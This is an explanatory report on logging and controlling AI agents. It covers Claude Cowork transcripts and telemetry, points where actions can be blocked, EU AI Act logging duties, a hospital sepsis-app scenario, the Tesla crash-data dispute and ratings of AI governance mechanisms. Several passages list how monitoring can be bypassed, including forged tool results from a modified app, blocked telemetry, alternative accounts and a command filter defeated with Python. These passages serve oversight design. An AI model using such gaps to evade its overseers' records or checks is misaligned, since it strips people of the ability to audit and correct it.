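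A user who asked for help with a poisoning could delete the content in the same way, leaving investigators with only 32 meaningless bytes. One remedy is to keep an encrypted copy on the server and give the key to an independent party, who would release it only under agreed conditions. The user could then no longer erase the record, but would have to trust whoever holds the key. That may be acceptable on an employer's laptop, but it takes away much of the privacy that people expect from a model on their own phone.

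### What tamper-evident logs cost

Several groups have built such logs for AI agents, and the measured overhead is small. Agent Flight Recorder combines a hash chain with Merkle trees, and Sello creates encrypted, signed receipts. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes a Merkle log for small connected devices. That log isn't specific to AI, but it shows what modest hardware can do. The figures below come from different machines.

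| System | Typical time per entry | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log | 512 bytes per entry, compared with 272 |
| Sello | 450 microseconds to create a receipt, 280 to check it | 467 bytes per receipt |
| Merkle log for small devices | Under 8 microseconds | Under 5 MB of memory for 100,000 entries |

An assistant that logged 1,000 events a day with Agent Flight Recorder would need about 190 MB of storage a year. The logging delay is negligible compared with the seconds a language model often takes to answer. About one entry in 100 took much longer than the rest, around 30 milliseconds, because the system was closing a batch and preparing to publish the batch's root.

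Agent Flight Recorder publishes those roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. This helps when two companies in a dispute never agreed on a witness. In the tests, only this step exposed a log that someone had split into two versions. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing a root for every 100 entries would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a network built on top of Ethereum, a large blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

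Publishing more often shortens the stretch of log that an attacker can erase. At one event a second, batches of 100 leave up to 100 seconds exposed, and batches of ten reduce that to ten seconds for about $23. If the network is unavailable, as when a laptop is on a flight, the agent keeps working and the exposed stretch grows.

These measures do not make the log complete, because an agent can still act without going through the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the program that passes on the agent's tool calls inside an enclave and using remote attestation to prove that it records every call. They have not built this, and it would work only if the agent had no other way to reach its tools.

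## Recording what an agent does on a user's computer

The company that runs an agent's model can record each action the model chooses, but not everything that happens on the user's computer as a result. Records of what happened to the files have to come from the computer itself, and records of what happened to an email have to come from the mail service.

### How the agent works, and what each side can record

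Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work, such as sorting files and drafting documents. When it runs on a user's laptop, it repeats five steps:

1. The Cowork app sends the conversation so far to the model on a server.
2. The model replies with text or with a tool call, which names a tool and the inputs to give it, such as a command to run.
3. The app checks whether the call is allowed, and asks the user if it needs approval.
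4. The laptop runs the tool.
5. The app adds the result to the conversation and sends it to the model, which chooses the next action.

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that the app reads and writes files directly, but runs commands and Claude's own code in a virtual machine on the laptop. Cowork also has cloud sessions, where everything except the user's local files and browser is on Anthropic's servers. A cloud session can reach those files only through the desktop app, and only in folders the user has connected.

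In a local session, the result sent to the server may omit what a command does later. Suppose Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes a script that deletes old files and schedules it to run every night. The result sent to the server is "Scheduled". When the script deletes a folder at 2 a.m., the server receives nothing, because no tool call is running.

The result can also be false. A faulty program might print "Done" after stopping halfway, or a user with a modified app could rewrite the result before sending it. The server would then store a false result in an otherwise accurate record, and the model would base its next action on that result.

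The laptop's own records can show that a program deleted a file at 14:02, but not whether the user asked for that, the model misunderstood, or a malicious web page tricked the model.

### From no central record to transcripts on a server

In March 2026, employers had little central record of what Cowork did. Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warned that Cowork's activity was missing from audit logs, data exports and the Compliance API, which lets business customers download records of how their staff use Claude. Conversation history was stored on each user's computer, and administrators couldn't export it. Anthropic advised organisations that needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work.

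By August, Anthropic was offering transcripts of Cowork and Claude Code sessions through the Compliance API. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* described this as a beta for Enterprise customers and listed the tool content in the transcripts as "web and MCP". MCP is a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools, so it was unclear whether the transcripts included ordinary commands and files on the user's computer.

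Anthropic's session transcripts record an agent's actions on a user's computer as tool calls and results. The sample transcript in Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* includes a call to read a file on the user's machine, followed by the file's text. The software company Hyrax also lists shell commands and file reads and writes among the transcripts' contents. By late November, Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* no longer labelled the Cowork and Claude Code transcripts as a beta, but still applied that label to newer additions such as the Microsoft 365 add-ins.

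Anthropic makes these transcripts from the requests that reach its servers and installs nothing on the device. Employees cannot easily avoid being recorded, because using the model through the employer's account creates the transcript. Recording on the server also means that the transcripts do not show, in Anthropic's words, "what occurred on the device".

Even for what passes through the server, the transcripts leave out the model's reasoning, its standing instructions, images and PDFs. By default they cut each tool input and text result at 10,000 bytes, a few pages of text, but a reviewer can ask for about a megabyte. Nothing hides passwords or personal details, so the transcripts need protection.

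Anthropic checks one part of what the app sends, the replies attributed to Claude. The app sends the conversation back with every request, so a modified app could insert a reply that Claude never gave. If Anthropic can't match a reply to one its model produced, the transcript marks it as unverified. Anthropic doesn't describe a similar mark for tool results, which its servers can't independently check because the results come from the user's computer.

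An employee can most easily avoid a transcript by using a different account or provider. The Compliance API doesn't return Claude Code sessions that use a separate developer key or that run through another company's cloud service, such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. An employer who wants a complete record therefore also has to block those routes.

The employer can also create gaps in the record. Anthropic records local sessions for this purpose only while the Compliance API is on, and only the organisation's Primary Owner, its most senior administrator, can switch it on or off. According to an Anthropic training course, nobody can fill in these gaps later.

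Cloud sessions can be easier to erase than local ones. Anthropic keeps local transcripts for six years unless the employer sets another period, and the Compliance API cannot delete them. But deleting a chat also deletes any cloud session Claude started from it, and staff can generally delete their own chats. The employer can keep such a session only by downloading it before the chat is deleted.

The computer usually holds another copy of a local session. Anthropic says that Claude Code stores its transcripts there as plain text for 30 days by default, and that the user can change the period. This copy helps a user resume a session, but anyone who controls the computer could edit it.

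### A separate stream of events

Cowork can also send telemetry, a stream of event records, to a server the employer chooses. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes the setup, which is available to Team and Enterprise customers. OpenTelemetry is a widely used format for such records, so companies can feed the events into security tools they already have. Cowork sends no events until an administrator enters the server's address.

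Events record prompts, requests to the model, tool calls and other activity. For a tool call, they include how long it took, whether it succeeded, and whether the user approved it or the app ran it automatically. An identifier called prompt.id links every event that followed from the same prompt.

By default, current desktop versions leave out the text of prompts and replies and the inputs to tools. An employer can include them with a setting on each managed device. Some older versions send this content unless the employer has turned it off, so two employees doing the same work might produce quite different records until both computers have the update.

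The device setting covers sessions that start in the desktop app, whether they run on the computer or in the cloud. Telemetry never includes the content for sessions that start on the web or in the mobile app, or for scheduled tasks that run in the cloud. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has its own telemetry settings, so an administrator has to set them up separately from Cowork's.

Telemetry can reveal sensitive information even with every content option off. It always includes the user's email address and the paths of connected folders, so a folder named "Redundancies March" would appear in the employer's security system.

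By default, the program that sends telemetry events runs on the user's computer and uses its network connection, so an employee who controls the computer could presumably block the events. The transcript would still show the session, so an employer who compared it with the telemetry could notice that events were missing.

Gaps inside a session are harder to find. Anthropic numbers the events, but the numbering restarts when a session resumes. A counter that never restarted, like the one in an attested filter's report, would be better evidence that no events were missing.

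### One task in three records

Suppose an employee types "Tidy my Invoices folder, then email the September invoice to Acme". The session runs on a laptop, and the employer has turned on both transcripts and telemetry, leaving the telemetry at its default settings. In this invented example, Claude does three things:

1. It lists the folder's 60 files.
2. It writes and runs a script that sorts the files by month. The script moves 57 files and deletes three that it treats as duplicates, then prints "57 files sorted".
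3. It asks an email connector, a link to the company's mail service, to send the September invoice. The employee clicks to approve this, and the connector replies "Sent".

The transcript contains the employee's request, the list of files, the script, the line it printed, the text of the email and the connector's reply. A careful reviewer could find the instruction to delete duplicates in the script, but would have to work out which files it removed. The invoice is a PDF whose contents aren't in the transcript, so a reviewer couldn't tell from the transcript if the file named "September" contained August's invoice.

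The telemetry contains one prompt, without its text, and three tool calls with the same prompt.id. It shows that the employee approved the third call. At the default settings, it omits the script, and it may not identify the mail service because connector names count as content.

Operating systems don't normally record every file that a program moves or deletes, so the computer's own system log is useful here only if the employer has already turned on file auditing or installed a security sensor. The log could then list all 57 moves and three deletions by file name.

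Even then, the script ran inside Cowork's virtual machine, and a log kept outside it might list the changes as made by the virtual machine software. According to Anthropic's architecture page, administrators' security tools can't inspect the virtual machine. However, Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes a newer option, in beta on Macs and Windows PCs, that lets an employer run its security sensor inside the virtual machine.

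| Question | Server transcript | Telemetry at default settings | System log with file auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the employee ask for? | The full request | No | No |
| What did the script contain? | Yes, up to the size limit | No | No |
| Which files did the script delete? | Not directly | No | Yes |
| Did the employee approve the email? | Not directly | Yes, but it may not show that the call was an email | No |
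| Did the connector report success? | Yes | Yes | No, if the connector runs on a server |
| Did Acme receive the email? | No | No | No |

Joining the records reveals more than reading them separately. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* says telemetry and Compliance API records share an account identifier. The telemetry also includes the employee's login name on the computer, which can link the telemetry to the system log.

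An investigator would start with the telemetry, which might show that the second tool call ran from 14:02:10 to 14:02:12. If the system log lists three deletions in those two seconds, and the script in the transcript includes a command to delete duplicates, Claude's script almost certainly removed the files. The times alone would be weaker evidence, because the employee or another program might have been working in the same folder.

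The join would also show that the script's report was incomplete. The script printed "57 files sorted", which is true, but the system log has 60 changes. Claude and the employee may not have realised that three files were gone. The same comparison could expose a false result sent back by the employee's app.

Timestamps are not always enough to match events, because every message in the transcript from one request to the model has the same timestamp, and the clocks on the laptop and the server may differ. An investigator may have to match events by their order, which is difficult if the agent makes hundreds of similar calls.

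None of the three records shows whether Acme received the email. The employer would have to ask the mail service, whose delivery record doesn't depend on Claude, the app or the laptop.

A system log can also reveal actions that nobody thought to look for. *My Security Sensor Just Flagged My AI Assistant* (2026) reports that a Windows sensor built by the blog's author raised an alert when the Claude desktop app read the Edge browser's cookie database. Cookies can keep people signed in to websites, so thieves often steal them. This is one person's report from one machine, and such an alert shows which program opened which file, but not why. Still, a transcript would include such a read only if it was part of a tool call.

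### Records from other vendors' agents

Other vendors' programming agents produce similar records, with different defaults. In late 2025, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which both run commands on the user's computer, could also export OpenTelemetry events. The table compares those late-2025 versions with Cowork as of November 2026, so Codex and Gemini CLI may have changed since.

| Agent | Telemetry before anyone sets it up | Prompt text, once telemetry is on | Tool inputs, once telemetry is on | Approval decisions |
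|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Off | Omitted by default | Omitted by default | Recorded |
| OpenAI Codex | Off | Omitted by default | Included | Recorded |
| Gemini CLI | Off | Included by default | Included | Recorded |

Codex's default protected prompts less than it appeared to, because someone who couldn't read a prompt could often guess it from the commands that followed. For example, a command that searches a payroll file for one person's name makes the user's question fairly clear. Cowork's default avoids this problem but gives an investigator much less information.

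Codex and Gemini CLI read their telemetry settings from files on the user's computer. An employer that managed the computer could impose its own settings, but on a personal laptop the user could turn the telemetry off.

At the end of 2025, GitHub's Copilot had a gap like the one Cowork had in March 2026. GitHub's audit log for business customers recorded changes to settings and licences but not the prompts that people sent from their own computers. Copilot's command-line agent does leave transcripts of its sessions. Archgate, a tool for checking software projects, can read these transcripts and Claude Code's. A company could collect the files from its staff's computers, but staff could edit them first.

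### Where an action can be stopped

Records help after an agent has acted. Blocking an action requires a control between the model's proposal and the action's effect, and there are five places to put one.

| Place | What it can block | Who can switch the block off | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model server | A request to the model, or a tool call before it runs | The employer's owners, or the vendor | Harm that the text doesn't reveal, or use of another provider |
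| Agent software | A tool call before it runs | The user, unless the employer has locked the setting | A modified app |
| Operating system | Access to files and system functions | Whoever administers the computer | Harm within the folders the agent may use |
| Network | Connections to addresses that aren't on a list | The employer, or the user on a personal computer | Traffic that takes another route |
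| Receiving service | The final step, such as sending an email | The service, or the customer's administrator | Anything that stays on the computer |

**The model server.** In August 2026 Anthropic introduced inference hooks, which let an Enterprise customer's own security server approve or refuse requests. According to Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026), Anthropic sends that server the conversation and waits for an answer before the model runs. If a further setting is on, Anthropic also checks with the server before any tool call runs. Before inference hooks, according to the same document, the only built-in blocking of this kind was in Claude Code's software on the user's device.

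The check runs on Anthropic's servers, so a user can't remove it by modifying the app. It also covers the whole conversation, so it may catch a harmful task split into innocent-looking steps within one session. But it can't predict everything a script will do, and it isn't available for Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud.

Agents make many requests, so even quick checks add up. A task with 20 rounds needs 20 checks before the model runs and up to 20 more before its tools run. If each check takes 0.3 seconds, the task takes up to 12 seconds longer.

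The employer also has to decide what happens when its security server is down. Anthropic's *Configure Inference hooks* describes two options, blocking requests or letting them through unchecked, after a wait of five seconds by default. A bank might choose to block requests and accept that an outage would stop all its staff from using Claude. A "shadow mode" records the verdicts without blocking anything, as SAFESHIELD's input check did in one experiment.

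The agent software, Cowork, can ask the user before it acts or have a classifier approve actions automatically. If the classifier produces no verdict, Cowork refuses the tool call. Users can switch between the two modes during a session unless their employer has removed the automatic mode. By default, employers' settings also stop staff from permanently approving connector tools that can change things, so a tool that sends email, for example, needs new approval for each task.

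These approvals work only if people read the requests. In the invoice example, an employee who has clicked "approve" forty times that day may not check which file is attached.

Claude Code users can add their own rules. Anthropic's example is a small script that checks each command and refuses any that contains "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it. A model could still delete the folder with a few lines of Python that don't contain that text. The rule helps prevent accidents, but the script in the example is in the project's folder, where a user could presumably edit or remove it.

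At the operating system level, a virtual machine limits what Claude's code can reach, and an employer can restrict which folders Cowork may use, as Anthropic's *Claude Cowork Enterprise Admin Guide* recommends. Neither measure prevents harm inside a folder the agent needs. The invoice script, for example, had permission to delete files there. Cowork's file tools also run outside the virtual machine, so Claude can still read and write files if the virtual machine fails to start, although it can't run commands.

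An employer can limit which network addresses the code in a Cowork session may contact. In a cloud session, the code runs in an isolated area, and all traffic from that area has to pass through an outside proxy that the agent can't reconfigure. In a local session, the virtual machine filters the traffic.

These limits don't apply to web searches, Claude's tool for fetching web pages or connectors, so they wouldn't stop the email to Acme. Changes to the list take effect only in new sessions, so an employer who discovers that an agent is sending data to a permitted address would have to end the session as well as change the list.

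The mail service that receives the request can refuse to send the email, hold it for a manager's approval, or cancel the connector's access. These controls work even if the employee has modified the app and the laptop, because email from the company's account has to go through the service. The employee could still send the invoice from a personal account.

No receiving service was involved in deleting the three invoices, so only the model server, the agent software or the operating system could have stopped the script. Each would have needed a way to tell a real duplicate from a file that only looked like one. A backup that the agent can't change would protect the invoices better, because the employee could restore them even if every check had approved their deletion.

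## Who must keep the records, and who can be made to

The European Union's AI Act will require organisations to keep logs for some AI systems, but its rules are harder to apply when two organisations each run part of a system than when one runs all of it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's logging rules apply only to high-risk systems. Some are systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. Others are safety-related AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, if the product needs an independent assessment. Most chatbots and phone assistants fall into neither group, so these rules don't require anyone to keep logs of them.

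Most of the duties fall on two parties. The provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. People who use AI privately don't count as deployers.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and major changes to the system, and help the provider and deployer monitor it in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must record when each use started and ended, the database they searched, any input that produced a match, and who checked the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to decide which events to log.

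Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, unless another law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) gives deployers a similar duty, also with a six-month minimum according to the compliance website Agent Liability EU. Each duty covers only logs under that party's control, and the Act doesn't define control.

A deployer who switched logging off would have no log to keep. But Article 26 of the EU AI Act also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, so a provider can oblige them to leave logging on by including that in the instructions.

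Article 25 covers companies that supply parts of a high-risk system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended this article and made breaches of the supplier rules punishable by fines. The provider and each supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. A company that builds its app on a downloadable model may never have contacted the model's developer, and it isn't clear whether the model's licence would count as the required written agreement.

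The Omnibus also delayed the logging rules. For the uses in Annex III, they start 16 months later than planned.

| Duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking content from systems already on the market before that date | 2 December 2026 |
| Logging for the high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

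Many older systems will be exempt from the logging rules for longer. A provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the start date can keep selling the same type and model without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

Medical devices may also face fewer requirements. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product laws protect people well enough to limit parts of the AI Act. It can limit Articles 12, 19 and 25, but not Article 26, so hospitals would keep their duties even if device makers lost some of theirs.

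Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output as artificial, even if the system isn't high-risk. The mark stays with the content and shows that AI made it. Marking doesn't satisfy the separate duty to keep logs, which stay with an organisation and record what happened.

### A medical app on a tablet and in the cloud

Suppose a vendor sells hospitals an app that warns nurses about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A small model on a hospital tablet scores each patient's temperature, pulse and blood pressure every 15 minutes. If the score is borderline, the app sends the readings to a larger model in the vendor's cloud, which decides whether to raise an alarm. The vendor rents its servers from a hosting company.

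The vendor is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and the hosting company is a supplier. The table shows who would have to keep each record if the app counts as high-risk and the vendor launched it after August 2028.

| Record | Who controls it | Duty to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Readings, local score and time, on the tablet | Hospital | Hospital, under Article 26(6) |
| Request, cloud score and model version | Vendor | Vendor, under Article 19 |
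| Server faults and restarts | Hosting company | None under these articles, but the vendor can require it by contract |
| Wi-Fi faults | Hospital | Unclear, because the AI system didn't generate the record |
| What the nurse did about an alarm | Hospital | Probably the rules on medical records, not Article 26(6) |

At 2 a.m., the tablet gives a patient a borderline score and sends the readings to the larger model in the cloud. That model generates an alarm, but the tablet loses its connection before the answer arrives. The vendor's log contains an alarm, and the tablet's log contains a request with no reply. Neither log directly shows whether the nurse received a warning.

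A regulator could argue that Article 12 requires the app to record whether an alarm appeared on the screen, because a missing alarm is the kind of risk the logs are meant to reveal. The vendor could reply that the article lists purposes for logging rather than specific events to log, and that its log shows the model working correctly. Until a court or an official guideline settles the point, it is unclear whether anyone must record a missing alarm.

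Other events have the same problem:

- **The app stops running.** The tablet's operating system might close the app to save memory, or the battery might run out. The app can't log an event while it is off, and the operating-system maker is neither the provider nor the deployer.
- **Only the vendor can read the tablet's log.** If the vendor encrypts the log and keeps the key, the hospital has the file but can't use it. Each could claim that the other controls it.
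- **A nurse passes an alarm to a colleague who never responds.** The software worked, so a log of inputs and outputs would look normal. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures in work shared by people and AI come from unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight, which system logs tend to miss.

A contract between the hospital and the vendor could cover most of these events. Article 25 doesn't require one, because its written agreements are between the provider and its suppliers, so the hospital would have to negotiate for terms such as these:

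1. The cloud records when it sends an alarm and the tablet records when the alarm appears, both with the same request number.
2. The tablet sends a signal every five minutes, so that the vendor notices if the app stops.
3. The hospital can read the tablet's log without the vendor's help, and copies it to its own server every night.
4. Both sides stop deleting records as soon as either suspects that a patient has come to harm.

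The second term would reveal that the app had stopped but not why. None of the terms would record a conversation between two nurses, and few hospitals would want an app that recorded such conversations.

### What data protection allows them to keep

The logs contain health data, so the simplest way to fill these gaps, recording everything and keeping it for years, may conflict with EU data-protection law. The Omnibus confirms that this law applies to personal data that organisations process under the AI Act. The law generally requires them to collect only the data they need for a stated purpose and to delete it when they no longer need it for that purpose, and it gives health data extra protection.

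The vendor could keep much less data than the hospital. It needs the request number, time, model version and score to find faults in its model, but not the patient's name. The hospital can keep the list that connects request numbers to patients. An investigator who wanted to rerun the model would also need the exact readings. The hospital could keep these too, and the vendor could store a salted hash of them to show later that nobody had changed them.

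How long the hospital should keep the records is harder to decide. A ward with 30 patients would produce 2,880 scores a day, or more than half a million in six months. Storing them is cheap, but they describe in detail how ill each person was and when. The hospital could delete most of them after six months and keep them longer only for patients who were harmed or complained. This would protect the other patients' privacy, but if a family first asked questions in the eighth month, the tablet's log would already be deleted.

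### The Tesla crash data

Lawsuits often take much longer than six months, and by then it can matter a lot who has the records, as it did in the Florida case *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S ran through a T-junction and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides and injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on, and the driver had looked away from the road after dropping his phone.

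Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) reports that the car's computer correctly recognised that the car was leaving the drivable area, but Autopilot gave no alert and the automatic emergency brake didn't activate. As the trial began in July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported the plaintiffs' claim that data and video also showed Autopilot detecting the parked car. These records could help a jury divide the blame between the driver and Tesla.

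Tesla's cars save a "snapshot" of data in a crash. IEEE Spectrum's *The Radical Scope of Tesla’s Data Hoard* explains that the car tries to upload the snapshot over its mobile connection and deletes its own copy once the upload succeeds. In one court case, according to documents cited by The Spokesman-Review, the car uploaded its crash data automatically and Tesla's system sent back a confirmation. Electrek (2025), which read the trial transcripts, reports that the upload happened within about three minutes.

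Tesla nevertheless told the plaintiffs that it didn't have the data. Their lawyers had obtained the car's Autopilot computer and asked a hacker known as greentheonly for help. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025) quotes the *Washington Post*'s account. In a Starbucks near Miami airport, greentheonly connected a flash drive containing a copy of the computer's storage to his laptop. Within minutes he found the data, which the car had marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

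Tesla later said in court that its servers had held the data all along, according to the *Post* report quoted by Pixel Envy. Electrek accuses the company of deliberately withholding evidence. Tesla's admission shows that its earlier answer was wrong, but it doesn't prove intent, because a company can fail to find a file through carelessness.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, as Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports. Tesla then asked the court to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to The American Bazaar, Tesla argued that the driver, who had been pressing the accelerator, was solely to blame.

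The system was designed so that, after the upload, the only readable copy would be on the server of Tesla, the company that the victims' side later sued. The plaintiffs found another copy because the car had marked its own for deletion but had not yet overwritten it, and because they could get the hardware. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* suggests that switching the computer on near an internet connection could have endangered the data. A lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal advises Tesla owners to have their insurer keep a badly damaged car until they know what happened.

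Like the signed receipts that a device and a server can exchange, the confirmation message was valuable because it left evidence in the car of what the server had received. A six-month retention rule alone would not have helped much, because a company that followed it could have deleted the snapshot in October 2019, almost six years before the verdict.

### Controls that exist, and the people they work against

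A legal duty also has to be technically possible to meet. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI while people are using it. Six monitor a system, seven verify evidence about it, and seven enforce limits. The 20 mechanisms include linking requests to accounts, filtering outputs, limiting how many requests a customer can send, and remote attestation.

Ansari compared academic papers with the documentation of four cloud services, reviewing Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's in detail and Amazon's more briefly. When the sources disagreed about how ready a mechanism was, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

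| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially | 15 |
| Near-term | The technology exists, but needs two or three years of further work | 2 |
| Requires research | Important parts are missing, and may take five to ten years | 2 |
| Speculative | Only an academic idea | 1 |

The 15 mechanisms rated "currently deployable" are based on technology already in commercial use, but a regulator couldn't necessarily rely on them. For example, companies already publish the results of safety tests on their models, which is enough for this top rating, but outsiders can't verify that a company reported every result honestly. Zero-knowledge proofs are in the "requires research" group. Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, appeared two months after the paper, but it wouldn't meet the paper's standard of commercial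 use.

Ansari's second set of ratings covers how well each mechanism works against four kinds of adversary: developers, deployers, users and people who retrain a model, each with low, medium or high capability. Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources. None is adequate against a highly capable deployer, such as a government, and only three offer even partial protection. Such a deployer can run models on its own machines, where a cloud company's filters, accounts and limits don't apply.

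A person with a downloaded model can avoid the cloud company's controls in the same way. But Ansari treats local deployment as a limit on what the ratings cover and doesn't rate it separately. In the hospital example, the ratings are a reasonable guide to what the vendor could do in its cloud, but they don't show whether any of the 15 mechanisms would work on the tablet.

A second person rated seven randomly chosen mechanisms to check the readiness ratings. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two, where the second rater was more cautious. Ansari reports a weighted kappa of 0.74. The unweighted kappa was 0.53. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises near misses less.

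Seven mechanisms are too few to establish much. At 95% confidence, these results are compatible with anywhere from 8 to 18 exact agreements if the second rater had assessed all 20. The check also appears not to have covered the 240 ratings against adversaries (each of the 20 mechanisms against 12 kinds of adversary), including those behind the finding about governments. That finding is still plausible, because it follows mainly from a government's ability to run its own machines.

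Ansari also points out that monitoring individual requests is much closer to surveillance of communications than monitoring a company's training runs is. It is unsettled whether existing privacy laws allow monitoring detailed enough for effective enforcement.

### Ways to reach each party

Law is only one way to make someone keep a record or run a check. The table compares it with four others.

| Lever | Whom it reaches best | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
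|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Providers and organisations that use AI | Duties backed by fines and inspections | Private users often have no duties, and new rules take years |
| Contract | Vendors, customers and suppliers | Exact events, formats and deadlines | Only the parties who sign can usually rely on it |
| App-store rules | App developers | Conditions for distributing an app | A store can't easily check a developer's server, and a PC owner can install software from elsewhere |
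| Procurement | Vendors that want a sale | Logging features, before the customer pays | Small customers have little bargaining power |
| Outside audit | Organisations that must admit an auditor, or agree to | Evidence of whether promised logs exist | An auditor can't recover what nobody recorded |

A legal duty can apply differently depending on who controls the system. From 2 December 2026, EU law bans providers from marketing AI systems that foreseeably produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, unless the systems have reasonable safeguards. The safeguards must take account of foreseeable attempts to get around them without significant technical changes. A filter that a phone's owner could turn off in a menu would presumably fail this test, but one that only an expert could remove by rewriting the app might pass. The regulation suggests that providers who keep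 control of a system, for example by running it through a website, could follow up reports of misuse. How the provider released the system, including whether it was open-source, can affect what counts as a reasonable correction.

Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office can order companies it supervises to keep data it needs for an investigation. It mainly supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. An order could stop a company from deleting crash data during a dispute, but it can't restore data already deleted.

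A hospital can act without waiting for a regulator, and it has the most influence over its vendor before it buys the app. At that point it can ask to see a sample log of a lost alarm. It could also have an auditor disconnect a test tablet and check what the tablet and the server each record. The test would be cheap and would reveal more than a written assurance that the product "supports logging". A small clinic might not persuade a large vendor to agree, but a group of hospitals buying together probably could.

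### Whether the provider or the deployer should have the duty

The case for placing the duty on the provider is that only the provider can build logging into the system. The sepsis app's vendor could add a logging feature once for every hospital that uses the app, whereas hundreds of hospitals would struggle to add it themselves. The vendor also knows which version of each model was running and can compare faults across hospitals. For consumer products, the provider may be the only party that can be given the duty, because someone who uses an app privately isn't a deployer under the AI Act.

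The argument for having the deployer keep the logs is that the hospital knows what happened to the patient. The vendor's log can show a high score at 2 a.m., but the hospital has the treatment record, the staff rota and the next morning's blood test. The hospital already has to protect medical records, so keeping the logs there avoids creating a second collection of patients' data at the vendor. It also means that the evidence isn't held only by a company that may have to defend its product in court, as Tesla did.

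Hospitals can also be defendants. If a nurse ignored an alarm, the hospital would have a reason not to preserve the tablet's log, so making the hospital solely responsible for the log would still leave it with a party that could benefit from its loss.

A better division would make the vendor responsible for what the app records and the hospital for keeping the readable log. Each would regularly send the other a hash of its latest entries, so that neither could rewrite its log unnoticed. The vendor would still need its own record of the cloud model's work, because the hospital can't observe that work.

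If a company had to keep logs of every conversation with a model on a private person's phone, it would have to upload them, which would remove one of the main reasons for running the model on the phone. Regulators could instead require the provider to build a log that the phone's owner can read, export and delete. Someone who had received dangerous medical advice could then prove it without the company storing everyone else's conversations. But an owner who had misused the model could delete the log, so this rule would help people who were harmed much more than it would help the police.
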